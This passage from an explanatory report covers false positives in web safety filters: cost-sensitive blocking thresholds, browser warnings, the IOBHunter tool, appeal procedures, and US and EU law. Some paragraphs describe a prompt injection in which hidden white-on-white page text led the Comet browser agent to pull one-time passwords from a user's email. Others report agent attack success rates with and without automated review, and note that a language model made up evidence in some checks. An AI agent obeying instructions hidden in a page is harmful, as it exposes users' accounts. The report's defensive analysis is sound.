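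The languages should include some that use the Latin alphabet without many accents, some with many accents, some in other scripts and some with little text online. Bilingual sites need their own group. A tester with a small budget should choose fewer languages instead of fewer sites per language, because the audit needs many pairs to detect a difference. Let *d* be the share of pairs in which the assistant refuses exactly one site, and *δ* the difference between the two false positive rates. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is roughly

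*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*².

The table applies this to three cases, assuming the two refusals in a pair are independent. If matched sites tend to pass or fail together, fewer pairs are enough.

| False positive rate in English | In the other language | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | about 1,560 |
| 0.05% | 0.28% | about 4,890 |

The last row uses the English rate from *Know Your Phish* and the average for its five other languages. At such low rates, a test with 170 items per language, like the one on emails, would probably not detect even a clear bias in the filter.

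Matching real sites shows whether owners in one language fare worse, but not which feature causes it. A Russian site may differ from its English partner in the language of its text, the alphabet of its name and its domain ending. The tester can change one feature at a time on artificial sites, as in the test of domain age. The first version could have Russian text on a Latin-script .com domain, the second the same text on a Cyrillic .com domain, and the third the same text under .рф. If the refusals start with the second version, the classifier is probably reacting to the encoded name, and translating more training pages won't help.

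The audit also needs confirmed phishing pages in each language. Without them, an assistant that checks nothing in Swahili would appear to treat Swahili sites perfectly, because it would never flag a legitimate one. The tester should keep the phishing pages on a closed test network.

The language of the user's request is another variable when testing an assistant. The tester should request every site in the same language, then repeat the requests in each site's own language. Each request should give the site's exact address so that search results don't affect the outcome.

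## Choosing thresholds, exemptions and milder responses

An audit can measure how often a filter blocks harmless sites, but the operator still has to decide how many wrong blocks to accept. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless sites. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on whose losses the operator counts.

### The cost of each mistake

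Let *p* be the probability that a site is harmful, C_fp the cost of a wrong block and C_fn the cost of a missed attack. Blocking the site costs (1 − *p*) × C_fp on average, because the block does damage only if the site is harmless. Letting it through costs *p* × C_fn on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule. The rule can justify refusing a site that is probably harmless, just as a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

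Suppose a user wrongly blocked from a bakery's site loses 1 unit, for the minute spent finding another bakery, and a missed attack causes a loss of 99. An operator that counts only these losses should block a site when the probability of an attack is above 1%. If the bakery also loses 9 units and the operator counts them, C_fp rises to 10 and the threshold to about 9.2%.

If 10,000 sites each have a 3% chance of being harmful, blocking them all stops 300 attacks and wrongly blocks 9,700 sites. The operator that ignores owners' losses counts 9,700 units of harm from wrongful blocks and 29,700 units of harm prevented, so it blocks the sites. Including the owners' losses raises the harm from wrongful blocks to 97,000 units, more than three times the harm the blocks prevent.

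The choice of threshold matters most to new sites. If 10% of new domains are harmful, a new bakery's site starts with an estimated risk of 10%, above both the 1% and 9.2% thresholds. To get below 1%, it needs evidence that is 11 times as common on harmless sites as on harmful ones. To get below 9.2%, it needs evidence only 1.1 times as common, which an ordinary-looking menu might provide.

Part of the bakery's loss may be a competitor's gain. Elkan warns that people often produce contradictory costs by measuring them from different starting points, so an operator that counts everyone's losses should count everyone's gains too. If a competitor gains 6 of the 9 units, the net cost of a wrong block is 4 and the threshold is 3.9%. That is still almost four times the threshold of an operator that ignores owners, and the competitor's gain does not compensate the owner.

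### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula works only if a score of 3% means that about 3% of sites with that score are harmful. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that many classifiers' scores rank cases correctly but are not reliable as probabilities.

One common cause, training on a collection with a larger share of harmful pages than real traffic, is easy to correct. Half the pages used to train PhishLang were phishing pages, while harmful pages are much rarer in real traffic. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the base rate changes. If a classifier trained on such a collection gives a page a 90% chance of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. In traffic where 1% of pages are harmful, those odds are divided by 99 and become 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%. An operator that blocks at 1% would still block the page, but one that blocks at 9.2% would let it through.

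An operator that can't correct the scores can choose the threshold by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes trying every threshold on a set of labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. If those cases come from a list of popular sites, the threshold will suit those sites but may not suit others.

### The case for strict defaults

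The best reason to block on weak evidence is that strong evidence often arrives too late. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 reported phishing addresses over five months, checking them every 30 minutes. The median address stayed online for 5.5 hours after the report. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the addresses, after an average of 4.5 days, and by then about 84% of the phishing sites were gone. The Safe Browsing figures come from its blocklist, so they leave out attacks that Chrome's own classifiers stopped.

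Attackers also lose little when a domain reaches a blocklist. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that blocklists detected domains bought by phishers a median of 16.3 days after registration. An attacker can use a domain during that time and then buy another. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* counts 2.2 million phishing reports between May and July 2026, 43% more than in the previous three months.

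Errors can do more harm when an AI agent is involved, because it can act before a person notices. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), once a user has started a task, Perplexity's Comet browser continues without asking for approval. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, hid instructions in a page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, it followed the instructions and fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. The paper concludes that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

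Attackers look for exemptions to exploit. DomainTools' *Industrial Spam Network* describes criminals who take over neglected subdomains of established domains because filters trust the domain's reputation. If an operator announced that it would be lenient with new bakeries, some phishers would soon disguise their sites as bakeries.

### What the strict case leaves out

Attacks are often short-lived, which is a good reason to block early and also to lift blocks early. If most phishing pages disappear within days, a block that lasts for months on the same weak evidence protects hardly anyone.

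The point about disposable domains supports using a domain's age as evidence. But if the score already includes age, an operator that also lowers the threshold for new domains counts their newness twice.

The danger from agents is the strongest argument for strictness because it raises C_fn. If C_fn is 990 instead of 99, the threshold falls back to 1% even with the bakery's loss fully counted. But an operator can lower C_fn by making its agent harder to hijack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no automatic review of its actions, 19% of the attacks succeeded. With review, 5.8% succeeded, which cuts the expected damage from a missed attack by about two-thirds. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's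 equivalent check.

Anthropic paid for these tests, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The tests also covered only attacks on the agent, and making the agent safer doesn't protect a person who types a password into a fake bank page.

As for exemptions, the criminals in DomainTools' account exploited the trust that filters give to old, respected domains. That is at least as much a reason to check established sites properly as to be strict with new ones.

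Attackers can also use strict filters to get honest sites blocked. Raaznet's *Attack Without a Hack* recounts how CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Spamhaus and dozens of other security companies blacklisted mahsaalert.com in February 2026 as a server that controls malware. According to Raaznet, nobody had broken into the server, and the attacker had only used malware that connected to the domain. The less evidence a filter requires, the easier this kind of attack is.

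### How people respond to warnings

A warning still lets users open the site, which makes it seem like a fair compromise, but it helps the bakery only if enough of them do.

Hong, Cranor and Egelman (2008), in *You've been warned*, sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. Of those who saw a warning that interrupted them, 79% heeded it. Only 13% of those who saw a passive warning closed the page, which was not significantly different from the result with no warning. The 2013 field study *Alice in Warningland* found similar results for interrupting warnings in real browsers, where users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

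In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analyzed nearly 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from early 2014. Users ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites that were new to them. For a business looking for its first customers, such a warning is nearly as bad as a block, since about 87 of every 100 new visitors turn back. The data are old and cover only malware warnings, and Google has not published comparable figures for its new "suspicious site" warning.

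If people can't tell right warnings from wrong ones, a warning doesn't justify a lower threshold either. Suppose 87% of people turn back whether the warning is right or wrong. A wrong warning then does 87% of the damage of a wrong block, and a right one prevents 87% of the damage of an attack. The harm and the benefit shrink by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 9.2%. A warning improves on a block only when the user has information the filter lacks, such as that the bakery is real and on the next street.

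Regular customers do have such knowledge, but it can mislead them. In a survey from the same study, people said a warning about a well-known site was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realize that attackers can infect a reputable site.

Almuhimedi and colleagues also explain why Chrome lets people continue past a warning. A determined user might otherwise switch off Safe Browsing or open the page in a browser that doesn't block it. The operator of an assistant that silently uses another site doesn't have this reason to offer an override, because the user doesn't know that a site was skipped.

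Requests for approval seem to fail in the opposite direction, by letting attacks through. Anthropic reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These prompts concerned commands in a test environment, so they are only an analogy for Edge's requests to use an unfamiliar site. But if people approve those just as readily, the prompts will turn away few of the bakery's customers and stop few attacks.

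People do pay attention to some questions. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. An assistant might therefore get more careful answers by naming an unfamiliar shop once, in its plan, than by asking about every page.

### Reading a page without acting on it

An assistant can also open a doubtful page but limit what it does there. It could read the bakery's prices and opening hours but leave the user to place the order. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) studies classifiers that make no prediction when a case is too close to the boundary, and a filter can apply a milder response to such cases.

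The table adds limited access to the earlier example. The costs for limited access are assumptions.

| Response | Cost if the site is harmless | Cost if the site is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0 | 99 |
| Reading only | 2 | 9 |
| Block | 10 | 0 |

Reading only has a lower expected loss than full access when 2(1 − *p*) + 9*p* < 99*p*, or when *p* is above about 2.2%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reading only when 10(1 − *p*) < 2(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or only when *p* is above about 47%. The operator would therefore block far fewer sites than with a single threshold of 9.2%. Sites between 2.2% and 9.2% would be slightly worse off, because they would go from full access to reading only.

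Parker describes how Chrome already separates sites that the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. Chrome sorts sites by their relevance to the task, but an operator could use the same mechanism to sort them by risk. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type.

The low cost of 9 for a harmful site depends on strictly separating the page's text from the user's accounts and private data. In the attack on Comet, reading a page to summarize it was enough to set off actions in the user's email. After reading a doubtful page, the agent would have to lose access to email, accounts and stored passwords for the rest of the task, or pass the text to a separate model without that access. It would also have to keep private data out of any web address it requests.

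This option suits a bakery whose customers mainly want information. A shop that takes all its orders through assistants would lose more, especially if competitors have full access.

### Other ways to limit wrong blocks

**Separate thresholds.** *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that when costs differ from case to case, each case can have its own threshold. For someone using an ordinary browser, a page with no form or download may be less dangerous than a login page. If a missed attack on the less dangerous page costs 20, the threshold for that page is 33%.

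An operator could also raise the threshold for new sites to protect their owners. Raising it from 9.2% to 20% implies that a wrong block on a new site does about 25 units of harm instead of 10. That may be reasonable for a shop trying to find its first customers, but anyone can buy a new domain, so phishers would benefit too. If a classifier's scores are too high for Hindi pages, correcting them is better than raising the threshold, because it removes the error without accepting more risk.

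**Larger allowlists** mostly help sites that are already fairly popular. Liu and colleagues checked 4,338 confirmed false positives from 2025 against Tranco, a public ranking of popular domains, and found only six in the top million. The vendor had already used a version of that list, so few matches could remain, but the result shows that the list does little for owners who are still blocked.

Ignoring domain age helps new sites a great deal, but it helps phishers on new domains just as much, and it gets some harmless old sites blocked. Suppose 2% of sites are new, and that 10% of new sites and 0.5% of old sites are harmful. A filter that doesn't know a site's age starts from the average probability of harm, 0.69%. With a threshold of 9.2%, it blocks any site whose page evidence is at least 14.5 times as common on harmful sites as on harmless ones. If it knew the site's age, it would need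 evidence at least 20 times as common to block an old site. It would block a new site unless the evidence was in the site's favour.

The assistant could **delay** using a doubtful site and check it again after an hour or a day. Many attacks would be gone by then, and a harmless site would become available without its owner having to do anything. But blocklists can take more than a week to catch a phishing page, so a short delay can't replace other checks. It also doesn't help customers who need the site right away.

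**Blocking one page.** Attackers who hack a bakery's site may add only a single phishing page. Liu and colleagues found that wide blocks on hacked domains had stopped people from sending email or making internet calls, and they recommend blocking only the malicious traffic. This protects the site's owner and, on a shared host, the other tenants. The Public Suffix List helps filters tell those tenants apart. However, an attacker who still controls the site can evade the block by moving the phishing page to another address on it.

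Blocklist entries could expire after 40 days unless a new check confirms them. In Lee and colleagues' study, the longest-lived phishing site lasted 38 days after it was reported. Complaints about wrong blocks often come months after the detection, so expiry would end many of those blocks before anyone had to complain.

The new check has to be careful. About 3% of the phishing sites in Lee and colleagues' study came back after appearing offline. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers often show scanners an empty page or redirect them to Google, so a blank page doesn't prove a site is clean.

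| Choice | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for one group | Harmless owners in the group | Users, if attackers join the group |
| Larger allowlist | Owners of fairly popular sites | Users who open a listed site that is harmful |
| Ignoring domain age | Owners of new sites, and phishers | Users, and a few owners of old sites |
| Delay | Owners whose customers can wait | Owners with urgent orders |
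| Warning | Owners with loyal customers | Owners nobody knows yet |
| Reading only | Owners whose pages mainly inform | Owners who depend on orders placed by assistants |
| Blocking one page | Owners of hacked sites and their neighbours | Users, if the attacker moves the page |
| Expiring entries | Owners of cleaned or resold domains | Users, if an attack resumes unnoticed |

### Looking for evidence that a site is harmless

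Most filters look for signs of harm. A new bakery that starts with a 10% chance of being harmful needs the opposite, which is what Liu and colleagues' search tool, mentioned earlier, tries to find. It is called IOBHunter, from "indicator of benignity", meaning a web page that links a domain to a legitimate organization or app. It works on domains that a detector has already flagged:

1. It searches the web for the flagged name, and for the root domain if both have the same owner.
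2. A language model reads the results and keeps pages that connect the domain with a legitimate organization or app. A security blog that mentions the domain in a report on an attack doesn't count.
3. The model rejects pages that any member of the public could have written, such as forum posts and social media profiles.
4. If a remaining page belongs to a government, the tool accepts it. Otherwise, it searches for pages that vouch for that source, and repeats the process for up to three rounds by default.
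5. If it finds a chain that ends with a government, it checks for solid evidence of harm, such as flags from more than five VirusTotal scanners. A site with such evidence counts as hacked, and a site without it as a false positive.

Liu and colleagues give the example of hillcrestfoods.com, which the vendor had wrongly flagged. The business directory ZoomInfo linked the domain to a real company, and a page on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website mentioned ZoomInfo, so the chain was complete.

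The team tested the tool on complaints that the vendor had already decided. The vendor's staff had cleared 99.22% of the sites for which the tool found a trusted voucher (its precision). The tool found a trusted voucher for 68.6% of the sites that the staff had cleared (its recall).

The precision is less impressive than it looks because the test contained 66,639 accepted complaints and only 669 rejected ones. A tool that approved every site would have scored 99.01%. IOBHunter approved 359 of the 669 sites that the vendor had kept blocked. Nearly all of those 359 had legitimate owners, but attackers had hacked 336 of them, and the test left out the final check for harm.

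The recall figure covers only sites for which an earlier search had found possible evidence online. The tool found a trusted voucher for about 38% of all 121,073 accepted complaints.

A two-month trial in 2025 gives a better idea of how the tool would work in practice. The vendor detected 15.1 million domains. The team removed those that matched known attack campaigns, which left about 1.07 million, of which only 16,033 had usable search results. IOBHunter flagged 6,571 domains for review because it found trusted vouchers for them. The reviewers confirmed 4,338 as false positives and classed 2,051 as hacked sites with legitimate owners. In the other 182 cases the voucher was wrong, mostly because the language model had made up evidence.

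Automatically unblocking all 6,571 sites would have released 2,051 where attackers were still active. The vendor avoided this by running the tool in "shadow mode", which recorded results without changing any verdict, and its staff then corrected the 4,338 errors. At the price the team gives for searches, one search for each of the 1.07 million domains would cost about $37,000, or roughly $9 per error found, not counting later rounds or the reviewers' time. A search took 35 seconds on average, which is too slow to run while a customer waits for a page, but the tool can still be used to correct a blocklist.

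The tool's main weakness is that many harmless sites have nobody suitable to vouch for them. About 98.5% of the domains it searched for had no usable results. Most of these domains were probably malicious, but they could easily include a new bakery's site. In the earlier test, 64% of the sites the tool failed to clear had supporting evidence on social media, which it ignores because attackers can create profiles too.

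Customers of website builders are also at a disadvantage. The tool sensibly doesn't extend trust in a root domain to subdomains that someone else controls, so a shop on Weebly must be vouched for separately. Subdomains of Weebly drew 2,125 complaints, far more than those of any other domain.

Sites outside the United States may do worse still. The hillcrestfoods.com example depends on an American agency and a large commercial directory. The language model's instructions give ".gov" as an example of a government address, while French ministries use gouv.fr and the Canadian government uses canada.ca. The model may recognize these addresses, but Liu and colleagues report no results by country or language. A market trader in Lagos or a family bakery in rural India may not appear in any directory that a government site mentions. Some site owners, such as activists in hiding, have good reason to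 stay out of official records.

An operator can measure this gap by running the tool on confirmed harmless sites from several countries and comparing the share it clears in each. Where the share is low, the operator could accept local business registers, chambers of commerce or trade associations as sources, after checking how easily a criminal could get listed there. Until then, it should not treat a site as suspect because no accepted source vouches for it.

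## Giving notice, hearing appeals and assigning responsibility

IOBHunter can clear some wrongly blocked sites before anyone complains, but only if an official source vouches for the owner. Other owners have to get the mistake corrected themselves. Suppose Chrome starts warning people that the bakery's site is deceptive, but the owner is sure nothing is wrong with it.

### Appealing a Safe Browsing warning

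The owner first has to find out about the warning. Google says it notifies owners through Search Console whenever it lists an unsafe site, but that helps only those who have registered there. Google's *Safe Browsing FAQs* recommends registering before anything goes wrong. Other owners tend to hear from visitors. In *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing*, Brennan (2022) describes getting a text from a friend whose browser had blocked snake.club, Brennan's small social media server.

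Anyone can look up an address in Google's *Safe Browsing site status*, but a site's owner may be unable to reproduce a warning, because whether Google shows one depends on the browsing context. Google's *Security issues report* advises owners to rely on the report in Search Console instead. Brennan often found different results in the browser, the public lookup and Search Console, and couldn't tell whether progress in one meant progress in the others.

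Search Console shows the type of problem, such as malware or deceptive content, and usually some sample URLs. When there are no samples, Google's *Social engineering (phishing and deceptive sites)* says that an owner who is confident the site is clean should request a review anyway.

Some harmless pages break one of Google's written rules. For example, if another company runs a bakery's order page under the bakery's name, Google may treat the page as deceptive unless it clearly identifies that company. The owner can fix this by adding the company's name and a sentence explaining its role, which is quicker than arguing that the page is honest.

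Site owners get less help when they have nothing to fix. Google says a good review request explains the problem, describes the repair and documents the result. *Needs guidance on false positives*, a post on GitHub, criticizes Google's guidance for being written as if there were always malware to remove. The post followed warnings about sign-in pages on servers that people run themselves with Yunohost software. The owner of a wrongly flagged page can only explain what the page does and why it looks the way it does.

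web.dev's *Request a review*, part of Google's site for web developers, lists the conditions for a review. The owner must have verified ownership in Search Console, typically by adding a code from Google to the site or to the domain's settings, and the clean site must be online. For phishing warnings, web.dev also offers a separate error form, which it does not describe as requiring verification.

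According to web.dev, a phishing review takes about a day, a malware review a few days, and a review of a site hacked with spam up to several weeks. After a successful review, warnings disappear within 72 hours. The help page for the security report gives a longer estimate, a few days to a few weeks even for deceptive pages. Reviews can be faster in practice, as when Selin got the block on statichost.eu lifted within hours through the ordinary review button.

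### The 30-day bar

Google warns site owners that requesting a review before fixing the problem can slow down the next review or get the site marked as a repeat offender.

Google labels a site a repeat offender if it repeatedly switches between following and breaking Google's rules within a short time. The owner gets an email and cannot request another review through Search Console for 30 days. Warnings continue during that period, according to the Google announcement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Force 30-Day Penalty Status For Repeat Offenders Of Safe Browsing*. The rule is meant to stop people who remove malware, pass a review and put the malware back.

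A harmless site can produce a similar record if the filter keeps making the same mistake. Google cleared Immich's domain, then flagged it again when the team created another test copy. Immich didn't report a 30-day bar, but Google's description of the policy contains no exception for repeated false positives. A shared host could also look like a repeat offender if a new phishing site appeared on it every few days, no matter how quickly the host removed each one.

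Google has also tested letting site owners report suspected false positives, but only if they came from an English-language help page, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tests reporting security issue false positives in Search Console*. In its current guidance, Google still invites Search Console users with "persistent or unfixable security issues" to contact it, but does not say whether they can do so during the 30 days.

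### Clearing copies of the verdict

In June 2023, a user told the developer of soupault, a program for building websites, that soupault.app would not open. The project's *Mistaken for malware* (2023) traces the problem to Quad9, a service that looks up domain names and refuses those on its blocklist. Quad9 had blocked the name because of a report from Bfore.ai, a security company. Other companies may have copied Bfore.ai's verdict or reached the same one independently. Visitors saw what looked like a broken site, so they had no reason to tell the owner about a wrong block.

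Quad9 replied the same day and promised to remove the block within four hours. Bfore.ai removed its flag within a day but insisted that it had not made a mistake. It said the site had shown "common behavior with other malicious servers" but did not explain what that behaviour was. After the developer's account became popular on the discussion site Lobsters, Bfore.ai investigated again and apologized. An unrelated malicious site at the same hosting company had caused the false positive.

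An owner can use VirusTotal to find other flags, but VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* explains that the service cannot change another company's verdict. The owner should scan the site again and then write to each company that still flags it. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* lists contacts for more than 100 companies. VirusTotal stores some results, so it may still show a flag after the company has removed it. The owner then has to send VirusTotal evidence of the removal.

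In *Safari shows "Fraudulent Website Warning" for clean domain* (2026), the owner of openvan.camp reports that Safari still warned visitors more than a week after Google, VirusTotal and other services showed the site as clean. The owner had removed an advertising network, so the first warning may have been correct. In *False positive 'Deceptive Website' warning for personal domain*, another owner got no reply after using Apple's review form and found that Safari uses lists from Google, Tencent and Apple, so an appeal to one company may not be enough.

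Google's *Terms of Service* forbids services that use its free list to treat an address as unsafe unless they have received updated information within the past 30 minutes. If they follow this rule, a correction reaches them almost as fast as a new listing. But if a company saves the verdict in its own list, or takes lasting action because of it, the error can persist after Google corrects it.

### How getwisp.online lost its domain

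In *The Risks of Using .online Domains*, ssiddharth describes buying getwisp.online from Namecheap for a small project and finding it on Google's blocklist soon afterwards, in early 2026. The .online registry then suspended the domain. Radix runs that registry, according to IANA's *Delegation Record for .ONLINE*.

ryan87, writing on a forum for domain owners, quotes Radix's message. It said that the domain had been suspended "due to its blacklisting on Google Safe Browsing". The owner was to follow Google's instructions for removal and contact Radix once the domain was off the list.

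But Radix had suspended the domain with a status called serverHold, which removes a name from the domain name system. The site no longer opened, and Google could no longer look up the domain to verify its ownership. The owner therefore could not complete the Google review needed to get the domain working again.

Registering with Search Console in advance would have solved only part of this. web.dev also requires the clean site to be online before a review, and a suspended domain can't meet that condition. The separate error form might have bypassed the ownership check, but Google would still have had no page to inspect.

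ssiddharth posted the story on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Within 40 minutes the domain was off Google's list, and ssiddharth thanked an "unknown Google hero". The owner still had to ask Radix to lift the hold, and the site later came back online.

Google and Radix were responsible for different parts of the damage. If the site was harmless, Google was wrong to list it. But a browser warning usually lets people continue, while Radix chose serverHold, which stops the website, email and anything else that uses the domain. Google requires services that show warnings from its free list to use words such as "suspected" or "possible", because a listing does not prove that a page is unsafe. Google Cloud's *User warnings* applies the same rule to the commercial version.

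Under the industry rule that ryan87 quotes, registries are to consider "the possibility of associated collateral damage" when they act against abuse. Radix could have checked the site itself, or asked the registrar to contact the owner before suspending the domain. If it had to act at once, it could have restored the domain temporarily so that Google could review the site. An operator that acts on someone else's list should take responsibility for that action, and should hear the owner's appeal without waiting for the list's maker to reverse its decision.

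### Facebook's block on the Kansas Reflector

The Kansas Reflector, a non-profit news site, had a large audience and still couldn't get a clear explanation. On 4 April 2024, it tried to share a column on Facebook in which Dave Kendall wrote about promoting a climate documentary and criticized Facebook. The Pitch's *‘Facebook has nuked our page’* recounts that Facebook rejected the link at least twice, so the Reflector posted a link to its home page instead. Within half an hour, Facebook had removed posts linking to the Reflector's stories from the previous four years, about 6,000 in all.

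Facebook told people who had shared links to the Kansas Reflector that the site was a cybersecurity risk. Wirestone and Smith (2024), in *Facebook has blocked Kansas Reflector*, report that links worked again about seven hours after the problem was first noticed. But Facebook still rejected the column itself.

On Friday, the journalist Marisa Kabas's site, The Handbasket, republished the column, and so did News From The States, which collects stories from the Reflector's parent organization. Smith reports that Facebook rejected the Reflector's links to both copies. Minutes later, Facebook removed all posts linking to either site. It restored the posts after about three hours, and by Friday night it also accepted links to the column.

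Andy Stone, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, apologized and blamed "a mistaken security issue". He said the problem was "at the domain level" and unrelated to the column's content. Facebook would not tell individual users about the mistake because, Stone told the paper, "You guys will cover it." Some people who received the false warning may never have seen a correction.

Techdirt's *Kansas Reflector Mostly Admits That Meta’s Blocking Of Their Site Wasn’t Deliberate* quotes the conclusion of the Reflector's later investigation. According to outside experts and a review by the newspaper's parent organization, Facebook's software had misclassified the column as a security risk and then blocked the domains of sites that published it. This explains why the blocking spread better than Stone's account does, because a fault limited to the Reflector's domain would not have affected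 two other sites just after they published the same text.

Error is also a more likely explanation than retaliation. Automated filters often make such mistakes, and deliberately blocking three news sites would have drawn far more attention to the column. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation, because Meta did not publish its records.

Techdirt argues that Meta may be unable to explain the error because a classifier combines many signals whose weights keep changing. That is a good reason not to demand a full explanation of every score. But Meta's records should show which page triggered the block, what kind of threat the software suspected, and why a verdict on one page affected the whole domain. The paper could have used those facts to challenge the block.

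### When publicity works faster than an appeal

The getwisp.online listing disappeared so soon after the Hacker News post that the post probably helped. If so, Google needed only minutes to correct the error once the right person saw it, and the owner's difficulty had been reaching that person.

We can't tell from a few stories how much publicity helps in general. Selin got statichost.eu unblocked without it. Brennan also posted on Hacker News, and the warning disappeared about six hours after the friend's message, but Brennan doubts that complaining sped things up. Techdirt has many readers, but it was still missing from Bing and DuckDuckGo for about five months, and neither company explained why. Owners who get a quick correction through the normal form have little reason to write about it, and the public seldom hears from owners who fail and have no audience.

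An operator can measure the effect by marking the appeals in its records that drew attention from journalists, employees or popular discussion sites, then comparing their waiting times with those of similar appeals that did not. If the publicized cases move much faster, the operator is prioritizing owners with an audience. A bakery is unlikely to reach the front page of Hacker News or have a news site take up its unanswered support requests, as Neocities did.

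Publicity can also lead to a wrong decision. A criminal can tell a convincing story about an unfair block, and a hurried employee may unblock the site without checking it. Operators should inspect publicized cases as carefully as any other.

### US law

US law gives the bakery little help. Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Act protects companies from liability for giving people "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material. It does not require them to notify a blocked site's owner, explain the block or hear an appeal.

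The Ninth Circuit applied this protection to security software in *Zango v. Kaspersky* in 2009. It ruled that Kaspersky was immune for blocking a Zango program that showed advertisements. The court observed that a dissatisfied customer could uninstall Kaspersky and buy a less restrictive product. The owner of a blocked program can't do that on the customer's behalf. In a separate opinion, Judge Raymond Fisher warned that such broad immunity could protect companies that block competitors for improper reasons.

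The same court considered that problem in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*. The two companies sold competing security software, and Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes had labelled Enigma's products as potentially unwanted to hurt a rival. In 2019 the court ruled that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. The case was at an early stage, so the court assumed that Enigma's allegations were true without deciding whether they were.

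In a second ruling in 2023, the court found that a security company can be making a factual claim that a court can test when it calls a competitor's product "malicious" or a "threat". Malwarebytes had used both terms, so Enigma could continue with a false advertising claim. The court treated "potentially unwanted program", which Malwarebytes had also used, as an opinion.

Neither Enigma ruling helps the bakery much, because Google doesn't compete with it and a mistaken browser warning is close to the kind of filtering that *Zango* protects. Even without the immunity, the bakery would need a valid legal claim, which the Republican National Committee failed to establish in its case over Gmail. These rulings come from one federal appeals court, so courts elsewhere in the country may decide differently.

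Section 230(c)(2)(B) fits removal from a search index less well, because the search company removes the site instead of giving users a tool to block it. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects removals made in good faith, and search companies can also rely on the First Amendment. In *e-ventures v. Google*, a federal judge in Florida first let a company sue over the removal of its sites as spam, then ruled for Google in 2017 because the First Amendment protected Google's choice of results.

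The question is largely untested for AI assistants. A filter that users can adjust, such as the one in Edge, resembles Kaspersky's product. An assistant that leaves out a site without telling the user is more like a search engine. If the assistant tells a user that the bakery's site is malicious, the company behind it may also have to defend a factual statement.

This gives companies a legal reason to say nothing. An assistant can reduce the legal risk by saying only that it could not open the page and used another source.

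### EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the right to an explanation and the right to complain mainly to users of the service that restricts them. Under Article 17, a company that stores content for users must explain why it removed or restricted something they provided and say whether it used automated tools. Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small ones, to offer a free complaint system for at least six months after the decision, and bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take disputes to outside bodies, whose decisions are not binding.

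Under these rules, a publisher using Facebook in the EU whose posts were removed, as the Kansas Reflector's were, could demand reasons and complain about the removal. But a bakery with no Facebook account would have no clear right to complain if Facebook removed customers' links to its website. The duty to give reasons also excludes deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and a platform may mistake legitimate posts for such content.

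These two articles probably do not cover browser warnings, because the browser does not store the bakery's site on the bakery's behalf. The act covers search engines, but lawyers disagree about whether an index stores content for site owners in the sense the articles require. Very large search engines must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. That duty may improve the system without giving an individual site owner an appeal.

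An AI assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine, since the act's definition covers results in any format. An agent that only opens a page for its user fits that definition less well. Either way, the bakery would still have to show that the rules on giving reasons and handling complaints protect a site owner who doesn't use the service.

The act may help more against a registry, which it treats as an intermediary service. Article 14 requires such services to apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. An EU owner in the same position as the owner of getwisp.online could argue that it was disproportionate to suspend a whole domain because of one outside listing, with no workable appeal.

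A 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users goes further in one respect, giving some rights to any business with a website in a search engine's results, even without a contract. Search engines must describe the main factors that determine ranking. If one removes a site because of someone else's complaint, the owner can inspect the complaint. That would not help a bakery if the search engine's own filter removed its site. The regulation's stronger rights to reasons and an internal appeal belong to businesses with a contract to sell through a platform. A shop that signed up to take orders through an assistant might qualify.

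In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation, so an owner should check which parts still apply before relying on it.

The Digital Markets Act may offer another route in the case of Google Search. It requires Google to give business users fair and non-discriminatory access. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google had broken this rule by demoting publishers under one of its spam policies. The act doesn't impose this duty on Bing, because the Commission decided not to designate it.

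| Law | Browser warning | Search index | AI assistant | Can an owner who is not a customer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(2)(B) | Protects the operator | Fits less well, but other protections apply | Untested | No, it is a defence for operators |
| Digital Services Act, reasons and complaints | Probably does not apply | Disputed | Unclear | Usually not |
| 2019 business-user regulation, if still in force | Does not apply | Applies in part | May apply to search or sales through the assistant | Yes, for limited information from search engines |
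| Digital Markets Act, fair access | Does not apply | Applies to Google, not Bing | Unclear | Possibly |

### A minimum procedure

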